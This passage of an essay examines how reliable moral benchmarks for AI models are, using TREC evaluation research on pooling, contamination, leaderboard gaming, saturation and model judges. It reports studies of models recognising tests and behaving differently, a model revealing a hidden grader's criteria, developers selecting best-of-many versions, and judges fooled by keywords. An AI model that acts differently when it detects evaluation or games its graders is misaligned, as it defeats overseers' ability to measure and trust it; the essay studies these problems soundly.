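TREC used scoring guides of this kind in 2003 for definition questions. For "What is a golden parachute?", the judge listed six facts, including that it pays executives who lose their jobs, and marked which of them each response contained. Voorhees reports a tau of 0.848 between rankings based on different judges. She also says that the judgments from TREC's question-answering tests cannot be used to score a completely new system, even though those tests ran for years. Moral advice is at least as open-ended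 as a definition, so builders should expect to revise their scoring guides as new models arrive.

It may be tempting to take most of the points from the strongest model, since its answers contain the most good ones. Search researchers tried something comparable, with a method that keeps reading from whichever run has recently produced the most relevant documents. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 in its top 100, and a third of the relevant documents that the method found came from that run alone. Voorhees compared this method with a sampling method on the same small budget:

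| Method of choosing documents | Tau with the full ranking, average precision | Largest drop | Tau with the full ranking, precision in first ten | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the most successful run | 0.980 | 2 places | 0.937 | 11 places |
| Sampling | 0.961 | 7 places | 0.999 | 1 place |

Neither method was better on both measures, but the greedy method could push a run down 11 places. Voorhees concludes that builders should look for an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest one. For a scoring guide, this means taking points from different kinds of models and from people, even if their answers contain fewer good points.

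### What happens when builders drop disputed cases

ETHICS and Scruples, both published in 2021, took opposite approaches to disputed cases. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ETHICS to contain clear-cut cases. For its section on everyday morality, they had crowdworkers write short scenarios describing an act that either was or was not clearly wrong. Other workers checked the labels, and the team dropped scenarios on which they disagreed. The longer scenarios came only from r/AmITheAsshole posts on which voters were nearly unanimous.

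For Scruples, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues used about 32,000 anecdotes and 625,000 judgments from the same forum. They kept anecdotes that had divided the voters and recorded how the votes split.

Dropping disputed cases can make a ranking look more stable than it is. Suppose two groups of judges agree on 700 of 1,000 cases and give opposite verdicts on the other 300. On the agreed cases, model A is right 95% of the time and model B 94%. On the disputed cases, A matches the first group's verdict 60% of the time and B 40%.

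| Cases used | First group's key | Second group's key |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | A 84.5%, B 77.8% | A 78.5%, B 83.8% |
| Only the 700 agreed cases | A 95%, B 94% | A 95%, B 94% |

The winner depends on which group judges when the benchmark includes all the cases. Keeping only the cases on which the groups agree makes A win under both keys and gives a tau of 1, even though neither group has changed its judgments.

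A stable ranking of models on a benchmark like ETHICS is no evidence of how they would rank on disputed questions. Builders who drop cases should report how many they dropped and why, and ideally publish the dropped cases so that others can rank the models on the full set.

### Where the comparison with pools fails

A fixed multiple-choice test has a verdict for every option, so it scores new and old models the same way. The same is true when a benchmark compares a model's yes-or-no answers with crowd votes, and when people judge each new model's answers afresh. In these formats, bias can come from the choice of cases, or from options that leave out what a model would have said, but not from unjudged answers.

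The direction of the error is also harder to predict on a moral benchmark. Unjudged documents in a search collection can only lower a new system's score, but the choice of moral cases can raise or lower any model's score. A claim that a new model beats older ones is therefore less reliable on a moral benchmark with biased cases than on an old search collection.

Bias in the choice of cases is also harder to detect. A test collection has a fixed set of documents, so researchers can go back and judge more of them, as they did with TREC-8. There is no complete list of moral dilemmas, so researchers can't check what a benchmark has missed in the same way.

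### Removing one model's contributions

Builders can still adapt the leave-out-uniques test. It needs no new human judgments if they have kept a record of where each case, answer option and scoring point came from. For each family of models:

1. Remove every case that the family wrote, and every answer option or scoring point that only it supplied.
2. Rank all the models again, and record tau with the original ranking and how far each model has moved.
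3. Remove the same amount of material at random, many times, to see how much movement to expect by chance.

Removing a whole family of models is better than removing a single model, for the same reason that TREC's stricter test treats a group's runs as one contributor. Where a model filtered the cases, the builders should instead put back the ones it excluded, or repeat the filtering with an unrelated model. For instance, Russo and colleagues could check whether their ranking changes if a model from another company does the job they gave GPT-4o-mini.

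Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 cases, 400 written by models from each of three companies, and one of those companies' models ranks first out of ten. Without the cases from its own company, it ranks fourth. If removing 400 cases at random moves it that far only twice in 100 attempts, its first place probably depended on its company's cases. Those cases may still be fair, because they may test something important that the others don't cover, so someone would have to read them to find out.

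Like the original test, this check can miss biases that all the contributors share. If the contributing models behave similarly, removing one will change little, just as removing one group's finds changed little in the web collections. The Sabir run exposed the bias in AQUAINT because it searched differently from the rest. A moral benchmark also needs some contributors that differ from the rest, and people are the obvious choice because they can write cases and answers without a model's help.

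If the ranking depends on one family's cases and reading them shows that they are slanted, the simplest solution is to leave them out. This makes the benchmark smaller and its scores noisier, but Voorhees advises search researchers to always prefer a smaller, fair set of judgments to a larger one that may be biased.

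## How long can a moral benchmark be reused?

A moral benchmark has no fixed lifespan, but it will probably become unreliable sooner than a good search collection. The TREC-8 collection, from 1999, still ranked systems reliably when Voorhees and colleagues tested it more than twenty years later. But AI models train on much of the public web, which may include the benchmark, and the public's moral opinions can change while the answer key stays the same. The ranking of models remains the same if these problems raise or lower every score equally, but they usually help some models more than others.

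### Cases and answers in the training data

When test cases enter a model's training data (contamination), the model may recall the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, for contamination. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and checked whether it wrote out other test questions word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of the questions and their answers in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. The other three reproduced none.

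Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models, 85.2. When the researchers counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while the others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have answered some of those questions without having seen them. Ranking all four models on the questions that had not leaked to any of them would be fairer.

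Scoring guides can leak too. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, though nobody had told it any ranges. A model could similarly learn the scoring points of a moral benchmark that grades free-text advice.

The 20 benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the evidence on values is less clear. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When asked to write out a numbered item, the models wrote text with an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item, about the same as a plain description of the trait being measured (0.32). The typical model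 therefore remembered no more than the gist. GPT-5 reached 0.56 and filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time.

Models were much better at choosing answers to reach a target score. They missed it by 0.45 points on average, compared with about 1.7 to 2.2 for random answers. Han and colleagues count this as contamination, but someone who had never seen the questionnaire could also work out how to appear devoted to tradition. The result shows that a model can present whichever values it is asked to, which it could do without having memorised anything.

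Contamination also varies a lot between safety benchmarks. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared three sets of harmful test prompts with a body of safety training text. The text contained or closely matched 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, but 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from XSTest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one safety filter was 57 points less accurate on newly written prompts than on published ones, though the new prompts were also more subtle.

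Some builders of moral benchmarks use recent material to avoid testing models on cases they saw in training. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used forum posts from the first three months of 2025, and Russo and colleagues used posts from the second half of 2024, which were written after the training data of the GPT models they tested had ended. This works only until the next generation of models trains on posts from those months. *CLASH* (2025), a set of high-stakes dilemmas, instead tested GPT-4o on ten situations from various websites and kept the sites where the model did badly on at least one type of question. Poor performance shows that the questions are difficult, but not that they are new to the model, because a model can fail on a case it has seen.

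### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without seeing any of the answers, by testing many versions and publishing the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, let a few companies do this in private. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.)

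To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. But a company that may withdraw the lower score can turn this chance into a better rank. If a score has standard error *s*, the best of *N* equally good versions will on average score

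true score + *c* × *s*

where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. A margin of 21 points means that *s* is about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would appear about 22 points better than it is.

The same thing can happen with a fixed set of moral cases. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 500 cases has a standard error of 1.8 points. If 27 versions are equally good but make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 3.6 points too high. The three leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study of 500 moral cases were only 0.6 points apart.

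Only part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. A developer who keeps the version that best matches the opinions of a benchmark's judges has partly fitted the model to those opinions. Training can increase this fit. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's final training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

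These preferences may also spread from one system to another. Parry and colleagues point out that search researchers often train new systems to imitate older ones that scored well on the same collection. A new system can therefore pick up the original judges' preferences even if its developers never looked at the judgments.

### Scores too close to separate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this with an index from 0 to 1:

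saturation = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The formula can be applied to Machidon and colleagues' three leading models by using the third-best score instead of the fifth. The gap between the first and third scores is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.0, so *R* is 0.3 and the index is 0.91, which Akhtar and colleagues would call very high.

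A study of 60 benchmarks on subjects such as knowledge, reasoning and coding found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The count depends heavily on the researchers' choice to calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of cases, which treats a benchmark with 10,000 cases as if it had 100. When they used the real numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated.

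*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warned that models were already approaching the top scores on benchmarks of moral values. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a safety benchmark that averages five datasets into one score. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of the four datasets that plausibly test whether models refuse harmful requests, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

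Saturation can therefore change what an overall ranking measures. When nearly every model passes three of these datasets, differences in the average come mostly from the others. About a quarter of HarmBench's prompts ask for copyrighted text, which has little to do with refusing to help with a weapon. Stewart and colleagues also found that a single underlying tendency to refuse could not explain the models' HarmBench results. They predicted the results better by treating the handling of direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests as three separate abilities.

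### When a model agrees with the judges more than a person does

As search researchers did, builders of a moral benchmark can estimate the highest meaningful score, or ceiling, by holding out one judge and scoring her as if she were a system. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this step in a test of whether a model can replace a human judge. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works like this:

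judge's score = average over cases of (other judges who gave the same verdict / all other judges)

Each judge is held out in turn, and both that judge and the model are scored against the remaining judges. In the earlier example about the brother's degree, the wallet and the tax fraud, judges 1 to 3 are always in the majority and each score 0.67. Judges 4 and 5 each score 0.50, so the average for the five judges is 0.60. Model A, which always gives the majority's verdict, averages 0.73.

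Model A agrees with the judges more than any one judge agrees with the others. A model can achieve this by predicting the majority verdict, so the result doesn't prove that Model A has memorised the answers. Nor does it make Model A a better moral adviser. To see when memorisation becomes the likelier explanation, suppose that on every case 70% of a population would give the same verdict, and that a benchmark uses five judges from that population.

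| Who is being scored | Expected agreement with the five judges |
|---|---|
| Another person from the population | 0.58 |
| A model that always gives the population's majority verdict | 0.70 |
| A model that has learned how these five judges voted | 0.75 |

The last figure is higher because the majority among five people sometimes differs from the majority in the population. On a large set of cases, a score clearly above 0.70 would mean the model had learned something about these particular judges. Builders don't know the 0.70 in advance, but they can recruit a second group from the same population. If the model's score drops with the new group, the model has probably been fitted to the original judges. If the score drops only with people of another age or country, the model has learned the opinions of one part of the public.

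A good model's estimates of average opinion can already be closer to the average than most people's own opinions are. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison favors the model, because it had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. The model still made some large mistakes, such as estimating 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4.

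Parry and colleagues found that the best search systems were already close to this kind of ceiling, and suggested that test collections may need an expiry date. For a moral benchmark, the ceiling is informative only if the judges agree with each other enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a related method for datasets in which different people judged different cases, and recommends using that method only where agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement among D3CODE's judges of offensive comments was below 0.2.

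### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark also loses value if models can distinguish it from real use and behave differently on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open-weight models could distinguish test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had a 71% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, compared with 82% for people in an earlier study. Larger models were slightly better at this, and training to follow instructions helped more than size did. Many models relied on format, and some that had done well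 fell to chance when format no longer distinguished tests from real conversations. A dilemma followed by two lettered options is easy to recognise as a test from its format.

A model's output may not show everything the model has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used similar measurements and concluded that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests.

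How this affects behaviour is less certain. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The researchers argue that benchmarks make models look safer than they are in use, but in this experiment the models complied least when told that the situation was real. Users rarely say that their situation is real, so neither of the two lower figures shows how the models behave in ordinary use.

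The differences between models are more worrying for a ranking. In these tests, which used harmful requests rather than moral dilemmas, one model's compliance rose by 30 points when the request was described as hypothetical, and another's fell by 44 points under one of the other introductions. Benchmark builders could check whether a moral ranking has the same weakness by presenting each dilemma both as a test question and as an ordinary request for advice, then ranking the models on each version.

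### Verdicts that go out of date

The relevance judgments in TREC-8 record what a topic's writer wanted in 1999, and later changes in public taste don't make them wrong. A moral benchmark, however, is usually presented as representing what people think now. Opinions can change a great deal within a few decades, as they did on same-sex marriage in many Western countries.

Suppose the majority has reversed its verdict on 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 cases since the answer key was written. Two models are each right on 799 of the other 940 cases, but on the 60, model A follows current opinion and model B follows the old one. With the old key, A scores 79.9% and B scores 85.9%, so the model with outdated verdicts ranks higher. With an updated key, the scores are reversed.

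The cases also age. Strimling and colleagues based their questions on a 1974 study but included taking a selfie and working on a laptop. Their ratings date from January 2023. Repeating the survey every few years would show how quickly such judgments change. Without repeated surveys, it is hard to say whether a moral answer key stays accurate for three years or thirty, and the time surely varies by subject.

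### Hidden cases, new cases and new judgments

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved | Comparing models over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cases hidden | Leaked cases and answers | Repeated selection, saturation, old verdicts | Easy while the cases stay secret and unchanged |
| Write new cases every year | Leaks, old verdicts and, if the cases are harder, saturation | Recognition, if the format stays the same | Requires running old models on the new cases |
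| Have people judge the old cases again | Old verdicts, models fitted to one group of judges | Leaked cases, recognition | Possible by rescoring saved answers |

Hidden test cases are not fully secret if the model runs on its company's servers, because the tester has to send the cases there. Singh and colleagues note that companies whose models LMArena reaches this way can collect every prompt sent to them. Hiding cases also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors or slant. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied had private test sets.

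Replacing the cases every year, as TREC does, makes it much harder to fit models to particular cases. But a drop in score from 80 one year to 74 the next may then only mean that the new cases are harder. The SMART group solved this by running frozen copies of its old systems on every new collection. AI developers often make that impossible by retiring old models. GPT-4.5, for example, was among the leading models in early 2025, and OpenAI retired it that summer. Builders can instead run whichever models are still available on both years' cases to see how much harder the new set is. But if those models had memorised last year's cases, the new set will look harder than it is.

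New judgments of old cases avoid this problem if builders have saved every model's answers. Builders can then score the same answers, including those of retired models, with both the old and new answer keys, and any change in the ranking must come from the judges. Only this remedy of the three separates changes in opinion from changes in the models. But it requires the labour of a re-annotation study, and a model that has seen the cases keeps much of its advantage wherever opinion has stayed the same.

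The remedies work best together, so builders could keep cases hidden for a year, publish them when a new set replaces them, and ask new people to judge a sample of the old ones. These steps don't stop a developer from submitting dozens of versions of a model. To address that, Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every result, bar developers from withdrawing any, and let each company test perhaps three versions at a time.

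## Can anything replace human judges?

Language models can replace human judges for some purposes, but less safely on moral questions than in search. A good model judge ranks search engines in much the same order as a second group of people would, although it may favour systems that resemble it. On moral questions, a model can match the majority verdict while misrepresenting the views of people who disagree with it. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by testing only whether a model's answers are consistent, so a model can pass with answers that are consistently wrong.

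### A model judge at TREC

In 2024, TREC ran a large test of a model judge, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024). The test used UMBRELA, a program that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3, the same scale NIST's judges used. The prompt includes instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. The 301 topics were recent Bing queries that TREC had released weeks before the deadline, so human judgments of them were unlikely to be in GPT-4o's training data.

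Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. NIST's judges graded the full pools for 27 topics without help. For another 29 topics, they saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, and for 30 more they also saw its grades and could change them. UMBRELA graded all 301 topics by itself. On the 27 topics judged without help, UMBRELA's grades and the judges' grades ranked the runs similarly.

| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over 27 topics | Average tau on a single topic |
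|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A tau of 0.890 means that about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs changed order. When Upadhyay and colleagues used random sets of nine topics instead of all 27, tau fell to 0.768 on average. Model judges, like human judges, therefore depend on averaging over many topics.

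UMBRELA was also more lenient. Out of roughly 330 passages per topic, NIST's judges rejected 172 on average and UMBRELA rejected 108. For a topic on what Marius had changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him. The NIST judge marked it not relevant. But NIST's judges were sometimes too lenient themselves. On a query about high cancer rates "on the east coast", UMBRELA rejected a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while the NIST judge gave it the top grade.

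Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace manual judgments for ranking runs. This is reasonable, because their tau of 0.89 is about what Voorhees found between NIST's judges and Waterloo's, although nobody had a second person judge the 2024 topics for comparison. They also conclude that having people check the model's work brings no obvious benefit. The evidence for that is weaker, because judges with and without the model's help worked on different topics, and the choice of topics also affects the ranking.

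Upadhyay and colleagues report no measure that gives more weight to the top-ranked runs, so their study doesn't establish whether those runs kept their ranks.

### The case against model judges

Soboroff, who also worked on the UMBRELA study, argues that nobody should use a language model to write an answer key. Deciding whether a document is relevant is what a search engine does. A model judge is therefore another search system, and scoring other systems against its labels measures how closely they agree with it. The judge would get a perfect score on its own key. A better system has to disagree with the judge somewhere, and it loses points each time it does. A new model may therefore look worse than the older model that wrote the key.

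Soboroff had seen something similar in an experiment he published with two colleagues in 2001. They picked documents at random from TREC's pools, labeled them relevant, and ranked the systems again. The best systems ranked among the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random labels had rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems. The best systems scored poorly because they had found relevant documents that the others missed.

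Human answer keys, like model judges, limit the performance a benchmark can measure, as Soboroff accepts, but this limit alone need not change how systems rank. For example, if a model judge gives the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time, and two other systems make mistakes unrelated to the judge's, the more accurate system should still score higher on average.

| System | Truly right | Expected agreement with the judge's labels |
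|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 90% | 100% |
| System X | 95% | 86% |
| System Y | 80% | 74% |

The key correctly ranks X above Y, even though X is better than the judge. But it ranks X below the judge's own model, because that model repeats all the judge's mistakes. The danger is therefore structured disagreement, which grows with the number of mistakes a system shares with its judge. Human judges make mistakes too, but a search engine is less likely to share them unless its developers have tuned it to those judges.

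There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz built a run using the same approach that had produced UMBRELA's judgments for TREC 2024. The run scored consistently higher under automatic judging than under manual judging. A lenient judge may also raise other runs' scores, so the number of places this run gained would be more informative. Clarke and Dietz also designed the run to exploit the judge, and an ordinary system would presumably gain less. Still, many search engines now use a language model to reorder their results, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites the experiment as a sign that model judges can be biased towards such systems.

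Model judges are also easy to fool. Rahmani and colleagues cite studies in which a model was more likely to call a document relevant if it contained the words of the query, even when the rest was random text. Adding the word "relevant" had the same effect. Developers might similarly learn which phrases raise a model judge's scores on a moral benchmark.

Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model trained on people's judgments of the same topics has information that the systems it scores lack, so its labels can still be useful. A model could also be used to catch a human judge's mistakes, although he warns that people tend to trust a computer's suggestions too much.

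### Dividing the work

Faggioli and colleagues describe a scale that runs from people doing all the judging to full automation. In between, people use a model's summaries or check its labels. Most of the group would rather have models assist human judges than replace them. They point out that a model doesn't get tired, isn't influenced by the documents it read earlier, and can judge in many languages. But relevance ultimately depends on what a user wants, and a model is not a user. The company that owns the model can also change it without telling anyone.

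They respond to the worry about circularity by arguing that a judge can be much larger and slower than any practical search engine, or have information that the search engine lacks. They concede that this may only move the problem. If people have to supply the extra information, human judges are still needed, and if a program can collect it, the search engines could use it too.

They also had GPT-3.5 rejudge the 10,828 passages in the pools of the 2021 Deep Learning track. This cost $112, or about one cent per judgment, compared with 25 cents for a person on a similar task. The same run ranked first under both sets of labels. According to Arabzadeh and Clarke, the two rankings of runs had a tau of 0.86, although the labels themselves agreed poorly with NIST's, with a kappa of 0.26. GPT-3.5 counted 2,695 passages as relevant, while NIST's judges counted 3,427, so not all model judges are as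 lenient as UMBRELA.

The model's labels were also worse at separating systems. With GPT-3.5's labels, 65% of the pairs of runs differed significantly in mean average precision, compared with 72% with human labels. The cheaper judgments would therefore need more topics to separate systems as well as human labels do, but at a cent each they may still be good value.

Faggioli and colleagues recommend having people and a model judge the same pool, then comparing the labels and the rankings before deciding whether the model's labels are good enough to release. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest a minimum tau of 0.9, roughly what two groups of people achieved at TREC-6. This standard is useful, but it should apply separately to systems built on language models, because favouring a few systems hardly changes the overall tau.

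Rahmani and colleagues made such checks easier by collecting and releasing 42 sets of model judgments for the same passages from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track. Many of these sets produced consistent system rankings but different scores. Arabzadeh and Clarke report that none had a kappa above 0.45 with the human labels.

### Telling the judge what the searcher wanted

Model judges often see only a short query, while TREC's judges traditionally had a full topic. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues tested whether a fuller statement would help in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026). They had language models write a description and a narrative for each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. Four open-weight models then judged the passages with and without the added text.

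| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the four models, query only | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Agreement among the four models, full topic | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Passages called relevant, query only | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Passages called relevant, full topic | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Passages called relevant by people | 44.3% | 31.7% |

(Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.)

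The models became stricter but were still more lenient than people. The collections also became slightly more reusable. In the leave-out-uniques test, Keller and colleagues found that fuller topics raised the AP correlation between the rankings from 0.58 to 0.62 for 2019 and from 0.68 to 0.73 for 2020, using nDCG over the first 1,000 results. With only the first ten results, fuller topics made almost no difference.

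Higher agreement among models doesn't mean they agree more with people. Keller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fröbe and others, which found that model judges agree with each other more than with human judges. In Keller and colleagues' 2019 results, the largest model's kappa with the human labels was 0.41 when it saw only the query. It fell to 0.37 when a model had written the topic from the query alone, and rose to 0.46 when the model writing the topic had also seen one passage that people had judged relevant and one they had judged irrelevant. A little information from people therefore seems to account for much of the gain, which fits Soboroff's exception for judges that know more than the systems.

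A moral benchmark could also give its model judge more details about the case, such as whether a brother had been promised help with his tuition, which would remove some misunderstandings. But a narrative that states which considerations should count already settles part of the moral question.

### Whose verdicts does a model judge give?

A model judging search results can aim at what one searcher wanted, but on moral questions it also matters which people the model resembles. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with people on five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, containing about 220,000 human labels. In three of the datasets, the models followed the average label more closely than individual people did.

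The researchers then averaged the labels separately for each demographic group. Both models agreed more closely with White annotators than with Black annotators in all five datasets. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation with White annotators was 0.05 to 0.25 higher. No other difference was consistent; for example, the models agreed more closely with women in four datasets and with men in the fifth.

Part of the gap may be due to group size. In four of the datasets, Black annotators made up 4% to 13% of the total, so their averages rest on fewer labels and are noisier, which lowers any model's correlation with them. A second analysis by Alipour and colleagues avoids this problem by predicting whether the model matches each individual label. A small gap remained after they accounted for how divided people were about a post and how easily each annotator took offence. If a model matches 60% of White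 annotators' labels, their estimate implies it would match about 57% of comparable Black annotators' labels.

Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together explained little of the overall variation, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding the annotators' individual tendencies and the properties of the posts raised the score to 0.213. Disagreement among people had one of the largest effects, and as in other studies, the models matched people best where people agreed with each other.

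The same pattern appears when models judge arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 choose the better of two arguments in 15,000 pairs that people had already rated. Where people had a strong preference, the smaller model chose the same argument 93% of the time and the larger one 95%. Where people were nearly evenly split, the figures were 55% and 57%, not much better than a coin toss. (These figures leave out pairs on which a model declared a tie or changed its mind when the arguments swapped places.)

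A high rate of agreement with people can therefore hide disagreement about how systems should rank. A model that always gives the majority's verdict can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but when used as a judge, it ranks systems exactly as the majority would. If a minority would put a different system first, the high agreement rate doesn't show it.

Agreement with the majority is enough if the benchmark covers only cases on which nearly everyone agrees. For divided cases, builders should make the comparison that Faggioli and colleagues recommend separately for each group, and check whether the model judge reproduces each group's ranking. Telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group may not be an adequate alternative, since Alipour and colleagues cite preliminary results suggesting that this doesn't bring its labels closer to that group's.

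### Testing consistency without an answer key

Some researchers try to avoid the question of whose verdicts are right. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025), for example, tests whether a model takes the same position when a question is put to it from opposite sides. A Gemma model generated the benchmark's 114,745 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In one pair, the model is asked to explain why it believes that sweatshops are bad for workers overall and, in the other prompt, why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. A model that argues both sides is inconsistent. It would be consistent if, for example, it condemned sweatshops in one reply and declined to defend them in the other.

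Another language model compares the two replies and scores the pair from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. If the tested model refuses one prompt, the pair scores 0, and if it refuses both, the pair scores 2. The final score is

consistency = 25 × (average pair score + 2)

which runs from 0 to 100.

The case for this design is that judging whether two replies agree is easier than judging which is right. People with opposed views on sweatshops should still be able to agree that a model has contradicted itself. The model judge does make some errors at this task. It gave an average score of 82 to pairs constructed to agree, while people who checked a sample gave 99. On pairs constructed to disagree, it gave 8 and people gave 3. If these errors affect all models equally, they shrink the differences between models without changing their order.

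The rule about refusals matters more, because a model that refused every prompt would score 100. Gupta and colleagues' own figures suggest that refusals don't drive much of the variation between models, although they say refusals do. The last column below shows some scores recalculated as if two refusals counted as 0, the same as one refusal.

| Model | Pairs with two refusals | Score | Score if two refusals count as 0 |
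|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 15.1% | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.2% | 66.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.3% | 42.9 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 24.6 | 24.6 |

Haiku drops from first place to third, so which of these models leads depends on the rule. But the large gap between the Claude models and GPT-4o hardly changes, which means refusals can't be the main reason for it.

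The meaning of the gap is less clear. The model is asked to explain why it believes something, but it may treat this as a request for a persuasive essay, and writing persuasive essays for opposing sides is not a contradiction. GPT-4o's low score may partly show that it does what the user asks, which is a fault when it advises someone about sweatshops but not when it helps someone write.

### Consistent but no better

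A more basic objection, which Gupta and colleagues concede, is that consistency does not measure whether a model's values are good. A model scores equally well whether it defends sweatshops in both replies or condemns them in both.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show that training can improve one kind of consistency without improving moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had the smaller Gemma model argue each one from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight answers at a time and compared them in pairs for the quality of their arguments, and the researchers trained it on the resulting preferences. Its answers then used many more words like "must" and "should". The researchers also tested it on material outside its training data.

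| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model changed its verdict half as often when the options were reordered, but it was just as likely to side with the narrator and slightly worse at finding the moral of a fable. With four worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict even less often, in only 2.1% of cases, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29%. This version would have looked best to anyone who tested only the order of the options.

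The evidence comes from one small model and a single training run for each of three set-ups, all of which showed the same split. It also concerns a different kind of consistency, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues changed the order of the options, while Gupta and colleagues, in VAL-Bench, change the side from which the prompt is written. The test of siding with the narrator is much closer to VAL-Bench, because it presents a conflict from both people's perspectives and counts how often the model agrees with each in turn. The model did not become more consistent on that test. The result is therefore a strong reason not to rely on reordering the options, but only indirect evidence against VAL-Bench.

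A test like VAL-Bench can still reduce the work of human judges. If a model argues for whichever side the prompt favours, it has no stable position for them to assess. If it takes the same position in both replies, they can judge that position once instead of judging each reply.

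## How many judges and cases are needed, and how can stability be tested before release?

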